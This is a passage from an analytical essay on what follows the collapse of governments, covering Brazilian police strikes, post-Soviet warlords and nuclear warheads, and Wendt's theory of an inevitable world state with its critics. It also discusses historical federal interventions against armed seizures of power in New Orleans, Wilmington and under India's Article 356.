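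Other strikes in Brazil show the same pattern, though usually more weakly. Mancha (2022), in *When the State steps down*, compared daily deaths in states with and without a strike and found that homicides rose by 45% when the patrol police stopped work, and by 65% on the second and third days. Homicides had not been rising beforehand, and deaths in car accidents did not increase, so the missing patrols are the most likely cause.

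Gangs did much of the killing. In the city of Fortaleza, where two gangs were fighting over the drug trade, Mancha checked criminal records for the people killed during a 2020 police strike. Suspected gang members made up about 70% of the extra deaths in the disputed districts. With no police around, each gang could attack more easily and knew that its rival could too. A truce might have suited both, but neither could trust the other to keep it.

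The two bodies of evidence are consistent because a few people can multiply a murder rate. If a different person had committed each of the 120 killings in Espírito Santo, the killers would have been about one resident in 33,000, and nearly everyone else could have been helping a neighbour. The events also differ, because a hurricane disrupts gangs and usually leaves the police in place, while a strike removes only the police.

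Quarantelli knew of exceptions. After Hurricane Hugo hit the Caribbean island of St Croix in 1989, crowds looted openly and some police officers joined in. He thought this required an unusual combination of a very destructive storm, deep inequality and a police force that was already corrupt or ineffective. A country whose government has just collapsed may well have all three.

Hurricanes and police strikes end soon, and help comes from outside. Brazil's federal government sent about 3,000 troops to Espírito Santo, and the police were back at work within three weeks. Studies of these events can't show what neighbours would do in the sixth month with no army on its way. Olson's argument about large societies suggests that voluntary guarding would decline much sooner in a city than in a village, while the rival gangs would still be armed.

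### Why most Soviet republics kept their governments

The break-up of the Soviet Union is the best modern case of many governments losing the central government above them at once. By the end of 1991 there were 15 independent states. Their factories had lost suppliers and customers, their currency was collapsing, and soldiers were unsure which country they served. In Ukraine, prices rose about a hundredfold in 1993 alone. Yet militia leaders seized the capital in only two of the 15 states, Georgia and Tajikistan. Azerbaijan came close in 1993, when a rebellious colonel marched on Baku and the president fled. The colonel became prime minister, but Heydar Aliyev, a former Communist boss, took the presidency and dismissed him the next year.

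Each Soviet republic already had its own parliament, ministries and police, and most could rely on them when the central government collapsed. In Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan, the local Communist leader became president and kept most of his officials. In the Baltic states, elected parliaments took over the ministries. The police in these republics no longer answered to Moscow, but they still had superiors in their own government.

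Georgia and Tajikistan had split into rival factions before they could settle down in this way. Georgia's president, Zviad Gamsakhurdia, fell out with the National Guard, whose commander joined forces with a militia called the Mkhedrioni ("horsemen"). Together they drove Gamsakhurdia out of Tbilisi in January 1992. In Tajikistan, rival regional groups filled the capital's squares that spring, and the president gave rifles to his supporters. By the end of the year, a militia coalition whose leaders included Sangak Safarov, who had spent 23 years in prison, had taken the capital.

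The warlords in Georgia and Tajikistan did not rule for long. The political scientist Jesse Driscoll interviewed former fighters in both countries for *Warlords and Coalition Politics in Post-Soviet States* (2015). He argues that the warlords needed a civilian president because foreign governments would not give aid and recognition to a gang of commanders. Georgia's warlords brought back Eduard Shevardnadze, the former Soviet foreign minister. Tajikistan's warlords chose Emomali Rahmon, a little-known farm director whom they expected to control.

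Each president then took advantage of having more warlords than he needed to stay in power. Suppose, with invented figures, that eight commanders install a president, any five of them can hold the capital, and foreign aid is worth 40 a year. If all eight share the aid equally, each gets 5. If the president offers five of them 8 each to help remove the other three, they have good reason to agree, and no commander can be sure of being among the five. The president can't safely keep fewer than five until he has troops of his own, so he puts militiamen into the police and army and promotes the ones who are loyal to him.

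By the end of 1995 Shevardnadze had jailed the leaders of both militias that brought him back to power. Safarov died in a shoot-out with another commander in 1993, and Rahmon still rules Tajikistan. Many ordinary fighters joined the state's security forces. Driscoll's account explains how the shooting stopped without foreign troops disarming everyone, but it doesn't describe a return to lawful rule. It also depends on foreign aid, because without aid to divide, the commanders in the example would have had little reason to accept a president or to turn on one another for his favour.

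### The warheads in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan

The Soviet break-up could have given nuclear weapons to new armies or to whoever overthrew them. Three of the new states besides Russia had long-range warheads on their territory.

| | Long-range warheads in 1991 | Last warhead left |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | About 1,900 | June 1996 |
| Kazakhstan | About 1,400 | April 1995 |
| Belarus | About 80 | November 1996 |

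Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan could not have fired the Soviet nuclear weapons left on their territory, because Moscow kept the launch codes. Ukraine might eventually have built its own controls, and some of its politicians wanted to keep the weapons. In January 1994 it agreed to send them to Russia in return for reactor fuel, security assurances and at least $175 million in American aid. Russia broke those assurances when it seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022, so a future government in Ukraine's position may be much harder to persuade to give up its weapons.

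The American money came from a law that Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar got through Congress in late 1991, which let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million in the first year. It bought secure containers and safer railway wagons, and paid to destroy missiles, silos and bombers. Some of it paid for housing for officers who would otherwise have lost their homes along with their posts. In 1994 an American team also flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan, enough for around two dozen bombs.

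American funding was slow to arrive, though. By May 1992, the Russian military had already withdrawn the short-range weapons, which would have been the easiest to steal. In those first months, the money mattered less than having one army that still obeyed orders and had somewhere to store the warheads. The funding became more important later, when Ukraine was nearly bankrupt and had to dismantle whole missile bases.

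The success depended heavily on governments that were still intact. The United States could pay, and Russia could take the warheads. If Russia had split among rival generals, the other three states would have had nobody safe to give them to. The republics' own governments needed less outside help to survive, at least at first, since most had kept their police and ministries running before much aid came.

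### Whether collapse frees people or brings new rulers

Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse at Cambridge, takes a more positive view of what follows the fall of a state. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), he calls a society a "Goliath" if a few people dominate the rest through violence and control of resources. He argues that such societies grew where rulers could seize stored food such as grain, control the best weapons and stop people from leaving, and that inequality then made them fragile. When they fell, many of their subjects escaped taxes, forced labour and conscription. Kemp cites skeletal evidence that people grew taller after the western Roman empire collapsed.

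Twenty years earlier, the historian Bryan Ward-Perkins had argued against this cheerful picture of Rome's end in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization*. Ordinary Romans had owned good pottery and lived under tiled roofs, and in Britain both almost disappeared. Cattle also became smaller. He thought living standards in some regions fell below pre-Roman levels.

Taller skeletons after a collapse don't prove that it made people better off, because a collapse can raise the average by killing people. If 100 families farm land that feeds them badly and 40 die, the other 60 have two-thirds more land each and may raise taller children. Kemp is probably right that many peasants lost little when tax collection stopped, but it is hard to call the change a liberation without counting the people who died. More recent evidence is also mixed. Leeson found gains in stateless Somalia, but Russian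 men's life expectancy fell by about six years between 1990 and 1994, even though their state had not collapsed completely.

Kemp's account of how domination starts also gives a reason to expect new rulers. Armed groups in eastern Congo settled where they could tax coltan on the road or food in the market, much as the early rulers he describes settled where they could seize grain. A modern country has many such targets, including ports, fuel depots and food warehouses, and people have few empty places to flee to.

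He doesn't recommend collapse today. He expects a global one to be far worse than Rome's, because of nuclear weapons and because most people now rely on distant suppliers for food and power. A Roman peasant could still grow wheat without the empire, but a family in Lagos or London would depend on whoever controlled the port for supplies.

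## The argument that political development ends in a world state

A global collapse might leave thousands of small armed domains. Wendt's reasoning in *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003) implies that even those domains would eventually merge into a single state. He guesses that today's nearly two hundred countries will take 100 to 200 years to merge, but his argument doesn't depend on the date.

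Wendt means that a world state is "inevitable" in the sense that a healthy puppy inevitably becomes a dog. The puppy doesn't intend to grow up, but it will unless something interrupts it. An asteroid, a plague or ecological collapse could likewise interrupt the growth of a world state. Philosophers call this kind of explanation teleological, because it refers to the end towards which something develops. Wendt accepts that his theory is hard to test because there is only one world to observe, whereas biologists can watch many puppies grow up.

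### A world state with national armies

Wendt considers what would have to change for the whole world to have what Weber called a monopoly on legitimate force. Countries would have to stop seeing one another as physical threats and commit to collective security. They could do both and remain sovereign. But they would also have to accept a higher authority with the right to make binding decisions about force, and then they would no longer be fully sovereign.

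Such a state could leave culture, the economy and local politics to its members. It would not need a single leader or an army of its own. National armies could carry out its operations, perhaps as NATO members do, as long as some common structure could "command and enforce a collective response to threats". In his 2014 talk *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary*, Wendt (2015) sums up the idea as a ban on national violence without UN authorisation.

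Wendt was too generous in 2003 when he thought the European Union was already close to meeting these conditions for its own region. The EU cannot order a member's army into action, and in the talk he named defence as the area where its members had given up the least control. He also expects a world state to be able to prevent secession, but Britain left the EU in 2020 after giving notice.

Letting countries keep their armies makes a world state easier to join but harder to distinguish from the United Nations, whose Charter already obliges members to carry out the Security Council's decisions. A government that refused to send troops to the world state would be breaking the law, but only other members' soldiers could make it comply. How much a world state would differ from the UN therefore depends largely on whether soldiers would obey it against their own government, and a treaty can't guarantee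 that they would.

### Nuclear weapons and the limits of fear

Hobbes thought states did not need a sovereign above them, partly because a state is much harder to kill than a person. The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that nuclear missiles have removed this difference, since they can cross any border and destroy a country in one blow. Wendt's account of Deudney's work compares older states to billiard balls and nuclear-age states to eggs. If states can no longer protect their people, they have the same reason as Hobbes's individuals to accept a common power.

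Deudney says only that this makes unification more likely, because he treats new weapons as coming from outside politics. Wendt adds that political rivalry itself produces them. A government that can't trust its neighbours arms itself, and the neighbours arm in response. Better technology can win a war, so rivals have to copy it or risk defeat. War therefore tends to become more destructive as long as no authority stands above states.

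But Wendt doesn't think fear of war is enough to create a world state, and he draws on the philosopher Gregory Kavka to explain why. One reason is deterrence. A nuclear attacker can't expect to survive the retaliation, so states are vulnerable but not desperate, and they may prefer a stand-off to giving up their sovereignty. The United States and the Soviet Union preferred a stand-off throughout the Cold War.

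Deterrence has to keep working. If the risk of nuclear war were 1% a year, the chance of at least one in a century would be about 63%, and at 0.1% a year it would be about 10%. Nobody knows the true risk, and few governments plan a century ahead, so even a serious long-run danger may not persuade them to give up their armies now.

The other reason is that Hobbes explained why people should obey a state that already exists, which is easier than explaining how they could create one. Suppose a secure union is worth 10 to a government, keeping its own army is worth 6 whatever the others do, and disarming while the others stay armed is worth 0. The government will join only if it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that the others will too. Joining is an easy choice once a union exists and can punish cheats, but until then mistrust can keep every government armed, even though all of them would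 be better off in the union.

Even if everyone submitted, the soldiers and police who enforced the agreement would still be armed, with nobody above them. Wendt thinks fear alone cannot solve this problem, since any force that guarded the guards would need guarding too. The coups in Niger and Guinea-Bissau show that this problem arises even within one small country.

### The struggle for recognition

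Wendt therefore needs a reason for people to start treating foreigners as members of the same community. He takes one from the German philosopher Hegel, who argued that people want recognition as well as safety. To recognise someone is to accept that they matter and that harming them needs a justification. An unrecognised slave or enemy may be killed at will. Groups want recognition too, because people can be killed simply for belonging to a group that outsiders don't recognise.

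He distinguishes "thin" recognition, which is equal standing before the law, from "thick" recognition, which is respect for what makes a person or a people special. People will always compete for thick recognition. A world state would only have to guarantee the thin kind and keep the competition non-violent.

Hegel thought that unequal recognition could not last. People who are denied equal recognition resist, and suppressing them takes a lot of resources. The master doesn't get the recognition he wants either, because he doesn't value praise from someone he considers worthless. Wendt concedes that very unequal societies have survived for long periods, since people fear death, get used to their place and find it hard to organise a revolt. He claims only that such societies eventually fail.

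The claim about the weak is more convincing than the claim about the strong. It is hard to explain why people join revolutions or die for their country if they want only safety. But slavery lasted thousands of years without masters growing dissatisfied enough to end it, and slave owners in the American South fought a war to keep it. If powerful people can be content with forced recognition, pressure for equality has to come almost entirely from the weak.

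### From a system of states to collective security

Wendt describes five stages. They are in logical order, and he allows for skipped stages and for periods of moving backwards.

He calls the first stage a system of states. No state recognises another's right to exist, and each treats the others as enemies. If one is much stronger, it conquers its neighbours, but the conquered peoples will try to break away unless it accepts them as equals. A state that conquered the whole world and did accept them would create a world state at once. If the rivals are evenly matched, they wear each other out until they agree to recognise each other, as European rulers did in the Peace of Westphalia in 1648.

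The result is a society of states. Governments accept one another's sovereignty but may still fight limited wars over territory or other gains. These wars become more expensive as weapons improve, and citizens have less reason to accept deaths in them because their country is no longer fighting for its existence. Over time, citizens push their leaders to settle disputes without war. The Second World War was a step backwards from this stage, but Wendt argues that even an Axis victory would not have lasted unless the winners had recognised the people they conquered.

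In the third stage, which he calls world society, all countries agree to settle disputes peacefully, and recognition begins to cover individuals as well as governments. This arrangement breaks down if a revolution brings an aggressive government to power, because nobody has promised to defend its victims. If that government threatens one country, a neighbor at peace with that country has a selfish reason to help, because a conquest would put a hostile army on a border that used to be safe. Countries that promise to defend each other are more likely to survive, and the practice spreads.

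That leads to the fourth stage, universal collective security, in which countries defend one another as a matter of course and think of themselves as a community, at least on security. Wendt points to NATO's survival after the Cold War as an early regional example. Kant and many later liberals expected development to stop at about this stage, with peaceful states that remain sovereign.

### Why collective security might not be the end

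Wendt points out that members of a collective security system would have no right to stop another member from withdrawing and then arming itself for an attack. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger withdrew from ECOWAS, though they did not attack anyone. Wendt thinks a deeper problem is that a sovereign state keeps the right to decide by itself that certain foreigners no longer count and may be killed. It may promise never to use that right, but a later government can break the promise.

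This shows that collective security can fail, but not that countries will respond by forming a world state. They might return to rivalry instead. Wendt gives some reasons to expect a world state, starting with the memory of earlier rivalry. The two world wars encouraged European countries to unite, and he suggests that an event such as a regional nuclear war could have the same effect worldwide. A war between India and Pakistan might do so, but it could also cause a famine far beyond both countries.

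He also thinks governments that already defend one another would find it hypocritical to refuse to make that duty binding, since the only reason to refuse is to be able to change their minds. But the same premise can support the opposite conclusion, because the more reliably countries help one another voluntarily, the less they would gain from a world state that could force them to help.

Wendt's most important reason is again recognition. If I respect your rights only by choice, you depend on my charity. You are secure only when somebody can enforce my duty to you. This is a good argument that weak countries would want a world state, and Wendt says that small powers and individuals mainly drive the process.

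Wendt considers the great powers "arguably the greatest hurdle", because they can look after themselves and have the most freedom to lose. He expects this to change as more destructive weapons spread to small states and to groups such as al-Qaeda, and as smaller countries federate to balance the large ones. Great powers would then find it safer to share authority than to face growing threats. North Korea, one of his examples, tested its first nuclear weapon three years after the article appeared. The great powers responded with sanctions, talks and deterrence, and none of them offered to give up sovereignty. This is only one case over about twenty years, but it fits Kavka's view of deterrence better than Wendt's.

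The fifth stage is the world state itself. In Wendt's theory, recognition has to come from someone else. A world state would have no outsiders, but Wendt argues that its own members would recognise it. It could also define itself against the violent past, as modern Germany does against the Nazi state.

### What the number of states shows

As evidence that history is moving toward a world state, Wendt cites the anthropologist Robert Carneiro, who estimated that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC. Most were villages or small tribes. Today there are about 200 states. The estimate is necessarily rough, but even if it is ten times too high, the number has fallen from 60,000 to about 200.

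The decline is much weaker evidence of when the number might reach one. In 1978 Carneiro projected that this would happen around the year 2300. In 1997 the political scientist Rein Taagepera projected a single state close to the year 4000. He had measured the areas of large states over 5,000 years and used an "effective number", which gives more weight to big states than to small ones.

The dates differ so much because they depend on the assumed rate of decline and the starting date. If the number of communities fell from 600,000 to 200 at a steady rate over three thousand years, it halved about every 260 years, and it would take nearly 2,000 more years to fall to one. Reaching one by 2300 would require a much faster decline. In his talk, Wendt placed the 600,000 communities 5,000 years ago rather than in 1000 BC, which moves the end point more than a thousand years later.

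| Basis of the projection | When one state would remain |
|---|---|
| Carneiro, 1978 | About 2300 |
| Taagepera, 1997 | Close to 4000 |
| Steady decline from 600,000 in 1000 BC | About 4000 |
| Steady decline from 600,000 five thousand years ago | About 5300 |
| Trend from 1946 to 1995 | Never |

The last row is there because the number of independent countries rose from 74 just after the Second World War to 192 by 1995, as colonies became independent and the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up. If that growth had continued, there would be about 1,500 countries by 2100. The growth has almost stopped since 1995, which is a good reason not to extrapolate from any of these trends with much confidence.

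Wendt argues that the countries formed since 1945 support his theory. In 1945 most people lived in empires that did not treat them as equals, and they fought for recognition and won it. He thinks they can join a larger union willingly only now that others recognise them. This is plausible for former colonies. But if both a fall and a rise in the number of states are evidence for the theory, the number can't be used to test it.

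### An economic model of how many countries there should be

In *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997), the economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore explained the number of countries as the result of a trade-off. A large country spreads the cost of government over more taxpayers, but it also includes more people who live far from the capital or want different things from the government.

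In their model, people live evenly spread along a line of length 1. Each country has one government, which sits in the middle of its territory and costs *k* however large the country is. A person at distance *d* from the government loses *gad*, where *g* is the value of having a government next door and *a* measures how quickly that value falls with distance. With *N* equal countries, the average distance is 1/(4*N*), so the total cost to everyone is *ga*/(4*N*) + *kN*. This is lowest when

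*N* = √(*ga*/4*k*).

When people can vote on borders, the stable number of countries is √(*ga*/2*k*), which is higher than an impartial planner would choose. People near a border pay the same tax as everyone else but get less for it, so they prefer smaller countries.

If *ga*/*k* is 80,000, the best number of countries is about 141, and voters would settle on 200, close to the real figure. If better communications and more similar tastes made distance matter only a quarter as much, these numbers would fall to about 71 and 100. Because both numbers depend on the square root of *ga*/*k*, distance would have to matter 40,000 times less before voters would settle on a single country. By this reasoning, a world state that ran everything would be very hard to reach by consent.

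The model is less of a problem for the limited state Wendt describes, which would control only the use of force. People may care much more about how far away their schools ministry is than about who forbids invasions. But in their later work on war, Alesina and Spolaore argue that when war becomes less likely, a small country needs less protection, so more regions can safely break away. Success in the third and fourth stages could then weaken the fear that was supposed to push countries into the fifth.

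### Whether people could choose otherwise

Wendt helped found constructivism, the school of international relations which holds that states' interests and identities depend on how they treat one another and can therefore change. Shannon (2005) objected in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* that Wendt's theory of an inevitable world state abandons this idea. Shannon argued that if people make world politics, they may move toward a world state or away from it, so a world state is possible but not inevitable.

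In his reply in the same journal, *Agency, Teleology and the World State* (2005), Wendt argues that a teleological theory makes people more aware of how their everyday actions help or hinder the outcome. In the original article, he had also accepted that people choose how and how quickly a world state forms, though not whether it does.

For political development to end in a world state, a world state must almost never break up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in each century without a world state, countries have a 10% chance of forming one. They will almost certainly form one eventually, after an average wait of 1,000 years. But if a world state then has a 5% chance of breaking up in each century, it will exist for only about two-thirds of the time in the long run. The chance of forming one must also never shrink towards zero, as it might if deterrence became very stable. Shannon seems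 right that nothing in the theory guarantees either condition.

A related objection draws on the British philosopher Michael Oakeshott, who distinguished people who share only rules of conduct from people who join together to pursue a common goal. Countries that founded a world state to create a just order would be pursuing a common goal, but they might never agree on what justice requires. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution demanding that it withdraw from Ukraine. Later that year, Vladimir Putin and Joe Biden each claimed to speak for a wider community and presented their own side as the defender of a lawful world order, but this brought them no closer to forming a community together.

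Wendt expects conflict and setbacks on the way to a world state, so one quarrel doesn't refute him. But he mostly imagines people struggling to be admitted to a common order, and says much less about powerful rivals who each want such an order on their own terms.

### Why a world state would have to be desirable

In 2003 Wendt set aside the moral question of whether a world state would be good. By the time of his talk, he considered the answer "essential to the explanatory story", because he thought peaceful democracies would take the last step only if they came to see their own sovereignty as wrong.

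Wendt's argument begins with the principle that power should answer to the people it affects. Iraqis had no say in the American decision to invade their country in 2003, and they could not hold anyone to account afterwards. One objection is that democracy is for a particular people, who may govern themselves as they like. Wendt responds with the boundary problem, which is that a people can't decide democratically who belongs to it, because someone must first decide who gets to vote on the question. He concludes that everyone on earth should have a say in how the world is divided, after which groups could govern themselves separately.

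He also considers immigration controls unjust because they make a person's chances depend on where they were born. But a world state as he defines it would control only the use of force. It would leave every border as closed as before, and so would not remedy an injustice that part of his case depends on.

Wendt argues that sovereignty permits too much killing. He imagines an American city where the government has lost control of an area to gangs, and says a liberal society would not tolerate the army killing hundreds of innocent residents to retake it. But people in democracies sometimes accept many deaths in such operations. In October 2025 more than a hundred people died in a police raid on gang-held districts of Rio de Janeiro, and polls found that most of the city's residents approved. Living under one government gives victims a court to appeal to, which foreigners usually lack, but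 it doesn't ensure that other citizens will care what happens to them.

### In defence of separate nations

At the same event, Burns's *What's Wrong With a World State* (2015) defended the nation state. Burns argued that people learn courage, honesty and self-government from particular traditions, that loyalty grows outwards from the family to the nation, and that a world state would give people nothing to love or sacrifice themselves for. He thought it would also have to wear down any religion or way of life that claims to be better than others, because such claims deny equal recognition. He expected distant officials to police private opinions in the name of equality, and saw the EU's regulations and Europe's laws against hate speech as early signs of this.

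Part of this criticism doesn't apply to Wendt's argument. Burns says Wendt opposes killing even in legitimate self-defence, but a world state that used armies to enforce its decisions would sometimes have to kill. The distinction between thin and thick recognition also resolves much of the worry about religion, since a state can protect believers from violence without approving of their beliefs. Wendt adds that India is a democracy despite having over a billion people and hundreds of languages. On the fear of despotism, which Kant shared, Wendt replies that a state that may kill foreigners without answering to them is already a despot from their point of view.

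Burns's argument about loyalty is stronger. A world state's soldiers might have to fight their own countrymen, and few people today feel enough attachment to humanity to do that. The political scientist Hans Morgenthau made a similar point in the 1940s, when he wrote that the American people had formed a community before they formed a state. He noted that 28% of the 278 wars between 1480 and 1941 were civil wars, so a common government does not by itself keep the peace. Wendt agrees that the community has to come first, and the disagreement is about whether his fourth stage will ever produce it, as he expects.

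Others value having many countries for its own sake. John Stuart Mill credited Europe's progress to its nations' "remarkable diversity of character and culture". One country can try a policy while its neighbours wait to see how it works, and people who dislike their country's government can sometimes move to another. Wendt's limited world state could preserve much of this, as long as its members kept secure control over culture and economic life.

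Defenders of separate states also argue that states can live under common rules without a common government, and that strengthening the United Nations would be a more realistic goal. The main difficulty, according to the 2008 essay *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, is that countries have become less willing to deal with problems that no single state caused or can fix. The collapse of a distant government is often such a problem.

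### Are states just warlords who have not yet been unified?

People sometimes make a simpler case for a world state by comparing today's governments to China's warlords, since neither group answers to a higher authority. They argue that because China eventually came under one government, the world should too. Tilly's account of how European states began gives the comparison some support.

But the warlords were fighting over a country that already existed, and most of its people remembered living under a single ruler, whereas the world has never had a single government. Most states also have a much better claim to rule than a warlord does, because their citizens and other governments accept them.

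The means that unified China are not available either. The winners there had foreign help, but no outside power exists to help unify the world. Nuclear weapons let a weaker state destroy much of a stronger one, so a larger army no longer ensures victory. Conquest has become rare even among states without such weapons. South Vietnam, in 1975, and Kuwait, for a few months in 1990–91, are among the very few recognised states that conquest has eliminated since 1945.

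China is also a convenient example. Western Europe broke up after the fall of Rome and has remained divided for about 1,500 years, despite attempts by Charlemagne, Napoleon and Hitler to unite it by force. Someone who began with Europe would predict permanent division. Wendt thinks countries will join a world state gradually and by choice, which is not how China's warlords came under one government.

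The comparison is more useful as a warning against a world state that leaves national armies in place. China's warlords kept their armies after 1928, and several soon rebelled.

### Who would restore order in the meantime

Wendt guesses that a world state will emerge between about 2100 and 2200. A child born in Port-au-Prince in 2026 would be in their seventies at the earliest of those dates. Even if his whole argument were correct, the child's parents could not use it to work out who will reopen the roads or when.

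He writes about relations between states and deliberately sets aside struggles within them. He mentions failing states only in a note, where he says the process has further to go there. Somebody has to govern those places in the meantime, and his theory is compatible with a militia doing so for decades.

He advises governments to accept international law and take part in joint institutions now, so that they get a good deal in whatever emerges. This might make rescues somewhat easier to organise. But until a common authority can compel its members to help, a fallen government still depends on countries choosing to send troops and money, and on how quickly they do.

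## What a world state could do when a member government falls

A world state would have its own soldiers, so it would not need to ask countries for troops after a coup. It could send its soldiers without the consent of whoever had taken the capital. Taxes could fund the force, so a large member could not shrink it by paying its dues late. The world state's police could also follow criminals across borders. Haiti's gangs get most of their guns from the United States, where Haitian police have no authority to search a warehouse or freeze a bank account.

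Under a world state, a junta would also have no outside power to turn to, whereas Niger's generals got money from a Chinese oil company and guards from Russia. Wendt says such a state would treat violent disruption as crime, so coup leaders could expect arrest instead of sanctions.

A government can have all these powers and still not use them. There is no world state to observe, but federations have had to decide whether to use their powers when armed men seized control of a member state.

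### Clark and Sohn's world peace force

*World Peace Through World Law* (1958), by the American lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, contains the most detailed design for a world government's army. Clark had advised the US War Department during the Second World War, and Sohn taught law at Harvard. The book proposes amendments to the United Nations Charter that would require every country to disband its armed forces over about ten years and keep only lightly armed police. The world's people would elect the General Assembly, and an Executive Council without vetoes would replace the Security Council.

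A UN Peace Force would then be the only army left. Johnstone's *Why We Need an International Standing Civilian Protection Service* gives its size in the 1966 edition as 200,000 to 600,000, with a reserve of 600,000 to 1.2 million. Volunteers would enlist as individuals, mostly from smaller countries, and no country could supply more than 3% of them. Five officers from the smaller countries would command the force under the Executive Council. It would have bases around the world, but none in the twelve largest countries.

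Individual enlistment matters because governments can recall the units they lend. During the UN's operation in the Congo in the early 1960s, several governments withdrew troops, or threatened to, to get the Secretary-General to change his policy. Ghana and Guinea threatened to put theirs under the Congolese prime minister, Patrice Lumumba.

Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff (2020) updated the design in *Completing the Collective Security Mechanism of the Charter*. They proposed a standing force of 600,000 to 1.2 million soldiers. Any unit of more than a hundred would have to include soldiers from more than one country, and members would have to let the troops cross their territory. They estimated that 800,000 soldiers would cost about $150 billion a year, or $21 for each person on earth, compared with the $234 per person that countries were then spending on their own armed forces.

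Even a force this large could handle only a few collapses at once. At four soldiers per 1,000 residents, the ratio in Somalia and Sierra Leone, 600,000 soldiers could cover 150 million people, fewer than live in Nigeria. Soldiers also need training and rest. If a third could be in the field at a time, they would cover 50 million people, or about four countries the size of Haiti.

Clark and Sohn designed the force to stop wars, and it would have had little authority over a coup. Clark wanted a world government to have power only over common defence and the prevention of war, according to Global Governance Forum's *Grenville Clark*. World courts could try individuals, including heads of government, but only for breaking world law, which mainly banned armaments and the use of force between nations. It is not clear that a colonel who used a few hundred riflemen to arrest his own president would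 have broken that law.

Lopez-Claros and colleagues also limit the force to keeping international peace and enforcing the Charter, though they would add a power to protect people from mass atrocities. If Benin's plotters had won quickly and killed few people, the force might have had no authority to intervene. It would also have to return to its bases as soon as possible after an operation, whereas rebuilding the police and courts in Sierra Leone and Solomon Islands took years.

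The plan might still prevent many coups, because it would abolish the armies that usually carry them out. Costa Rica gave up its army in 1948, and no coup has succeeded there since. Haiti also disbanded its army, in 1995, but its gangs eventually outgunned the police. Disarmament would therefore probably do more against coups than against gangs, unless the world force also had to disarm the gangs.

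The United States and the Soviet Union came close to endorsing something similar. In 1961 their negotiators agreed on principles for complete disarmament, with inspections and a UN peace force. In *The Clark-Sohn Plan*, Baratta blames the failure to carry them out on the insecurity of a world without a common authority, and on the Cuban missile crisis and the Vietnam War, which made people forget the agreement.

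### New Orleans in 1874 and Wilmington in 1898

The United States constitution requires the federal government to protect a state against violence within its borders if the state's legislature or governor asks. Two seizures of power a generation apart show how much the fulfilment of this duty depends on what the president wants.

During Reconstruction, after the Civil War, federal troops remained in the former slave states and Black men there gained the vote. Louisiana's Republican governor, William Pitt Kellogg, relied on the support of the troops and Black voters. The White League, a militia made up largely of former Confederate soldiers, wanted to replace him with the Democrat who had claimed victory in the disputed 1872 election. On 14 September 1874, several thousand of its members defeated the New Orleans police and the state militia in a street battle that killed around thirty people.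 They took the statehouse and the arsenal, while Kellogg sheltered in the federal customs house.

Kellogg asked for help. President Ulysses Grant ordered the League to disperse within five days and sent soldiers and warships. The League gave up the buildings without fighting the army, and Kellogg was back in office within a week.

Nobody went to prison for the attack, and support in the North for this kind of rescue was fading. In January 1875 soldiers removed five Democrats from Louisiana's legislature during a dispute over seats, which led to protest meetings in Boston and New York. Two years later, after another disputed election, armed supporters of the Democratic claimant took over the courts and police stations in New Orleans, and Grant let them stay. In April 1877 the new president, Rutherford Hayes, ordered the soldiers near the statehouse back to barracks, and the Republican claimant's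 government collapsed. Historians usually date the end of Reconstruction to this withdrawal.

Wilmington was North Carolina's largest city in 1898, with a Black majority and both Black and white officials in its government. On 10 November, two days after Democrats won the state elections with the help of fraud and intimidation, a white mob burned the offices of the city's Black newspaper. White gunmen then killed Black residents in the streets. Estimates of the death toll range from 14 to more than 60. The mob's leaders forced the mayor, the aldermen and the police chief to resign at gunpoint, and Alfred Waddell, a former Confederate officer, became mayor the same day.

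The governor sent in the state militia, which joined the attack on Black residents. He did not ask for federal troops. A Black woman in Wilmington wrote to President William McKinley begging for help, but he did nothing. McKinley could have acted without a request from the governor, because an 1871 law let the president use force when a state failed to protect people's constitutional rights. President Dwight Eisenhower relied on that law in 1957 when he sent soldiers to Little Rock, Arkansas, to protect Black schoolchildren.

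| | New Orleans, 1874 | New Orleans, 1877 | Wilmington, 1898 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What armed men seized | State government | Courts and police stations | City government |
| Request for federal troops | From the governor | From the Republican claimant | None from the governor |
| Federal response | Soldiers and warships | Soldiers guarded the statehouse, then left | None |
| Size of the federal army | Under 30,000 | Under 30,000 | More than 100,000 |
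| Result | Governor restored | Seizure stood | Seizure stood |

The federal army was several times larger in 1898 than in 1874 because the country had just fought Spain, so McKinley had more than enough soldiers to retake one city. But his party could now win the presidency without Black voters in the South, and he wanted to reconcile white Southerners with the North. A month after the killings, he toured the South and proposed that the federal government help care for Confederate graves.

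Plotters consider how likely the federal army is to intervene. Suppose they have a 90% chance of beating the local police, and the federal army always wins if it comes. If the army has a 95% chance of coming, the plotters have a 4.5% chance of keeping power. If it has only a 10% chance of coming, they have an 81% chance, and a larger army would not reduce it. By 1898 Southern Democrats had seen more than twenty years of federal inaction.

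The effects lasted for generations. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 5,000 in 1900, after a new state constitution imposed literacy and property tests. North Carolina adopted a literacy test in 1900. Most Black Southerners could not vote freely until after the Voting Rights Act of 1965. The states still held elections, and the federal government, though strong, protected the results of the seizures by accepting the winners as lawful.

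### India's power to dismiss state governments

India's central government can take over a state without waiting for a request. Under Article 356 of the constitution, the president may impose President's Rule if the state's government "cannot be carried on in accordance with the provisions of this Constitution". In practice the prime minister's cabinet decides. The central government then runs the state through a governor it has appointed. Parliament must approve President's Rule within two months and renew it every six months, and it generally cannot last more than three years.

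Bhimrao Ambedkar, who led the drafting of India's constitution, hoped the article would never be used. Central governments had used it about a hundred times by 1994, often against their rivals. In 1959 they removed an elected Communist government in Kerala. The Janata party won the national election in 1977 and dismissed nine state governments run by the Congress party. Congress returned to power in 1980 and dismissed nine run by its opponents, though none of these 18 governments had fallen to an armed group.

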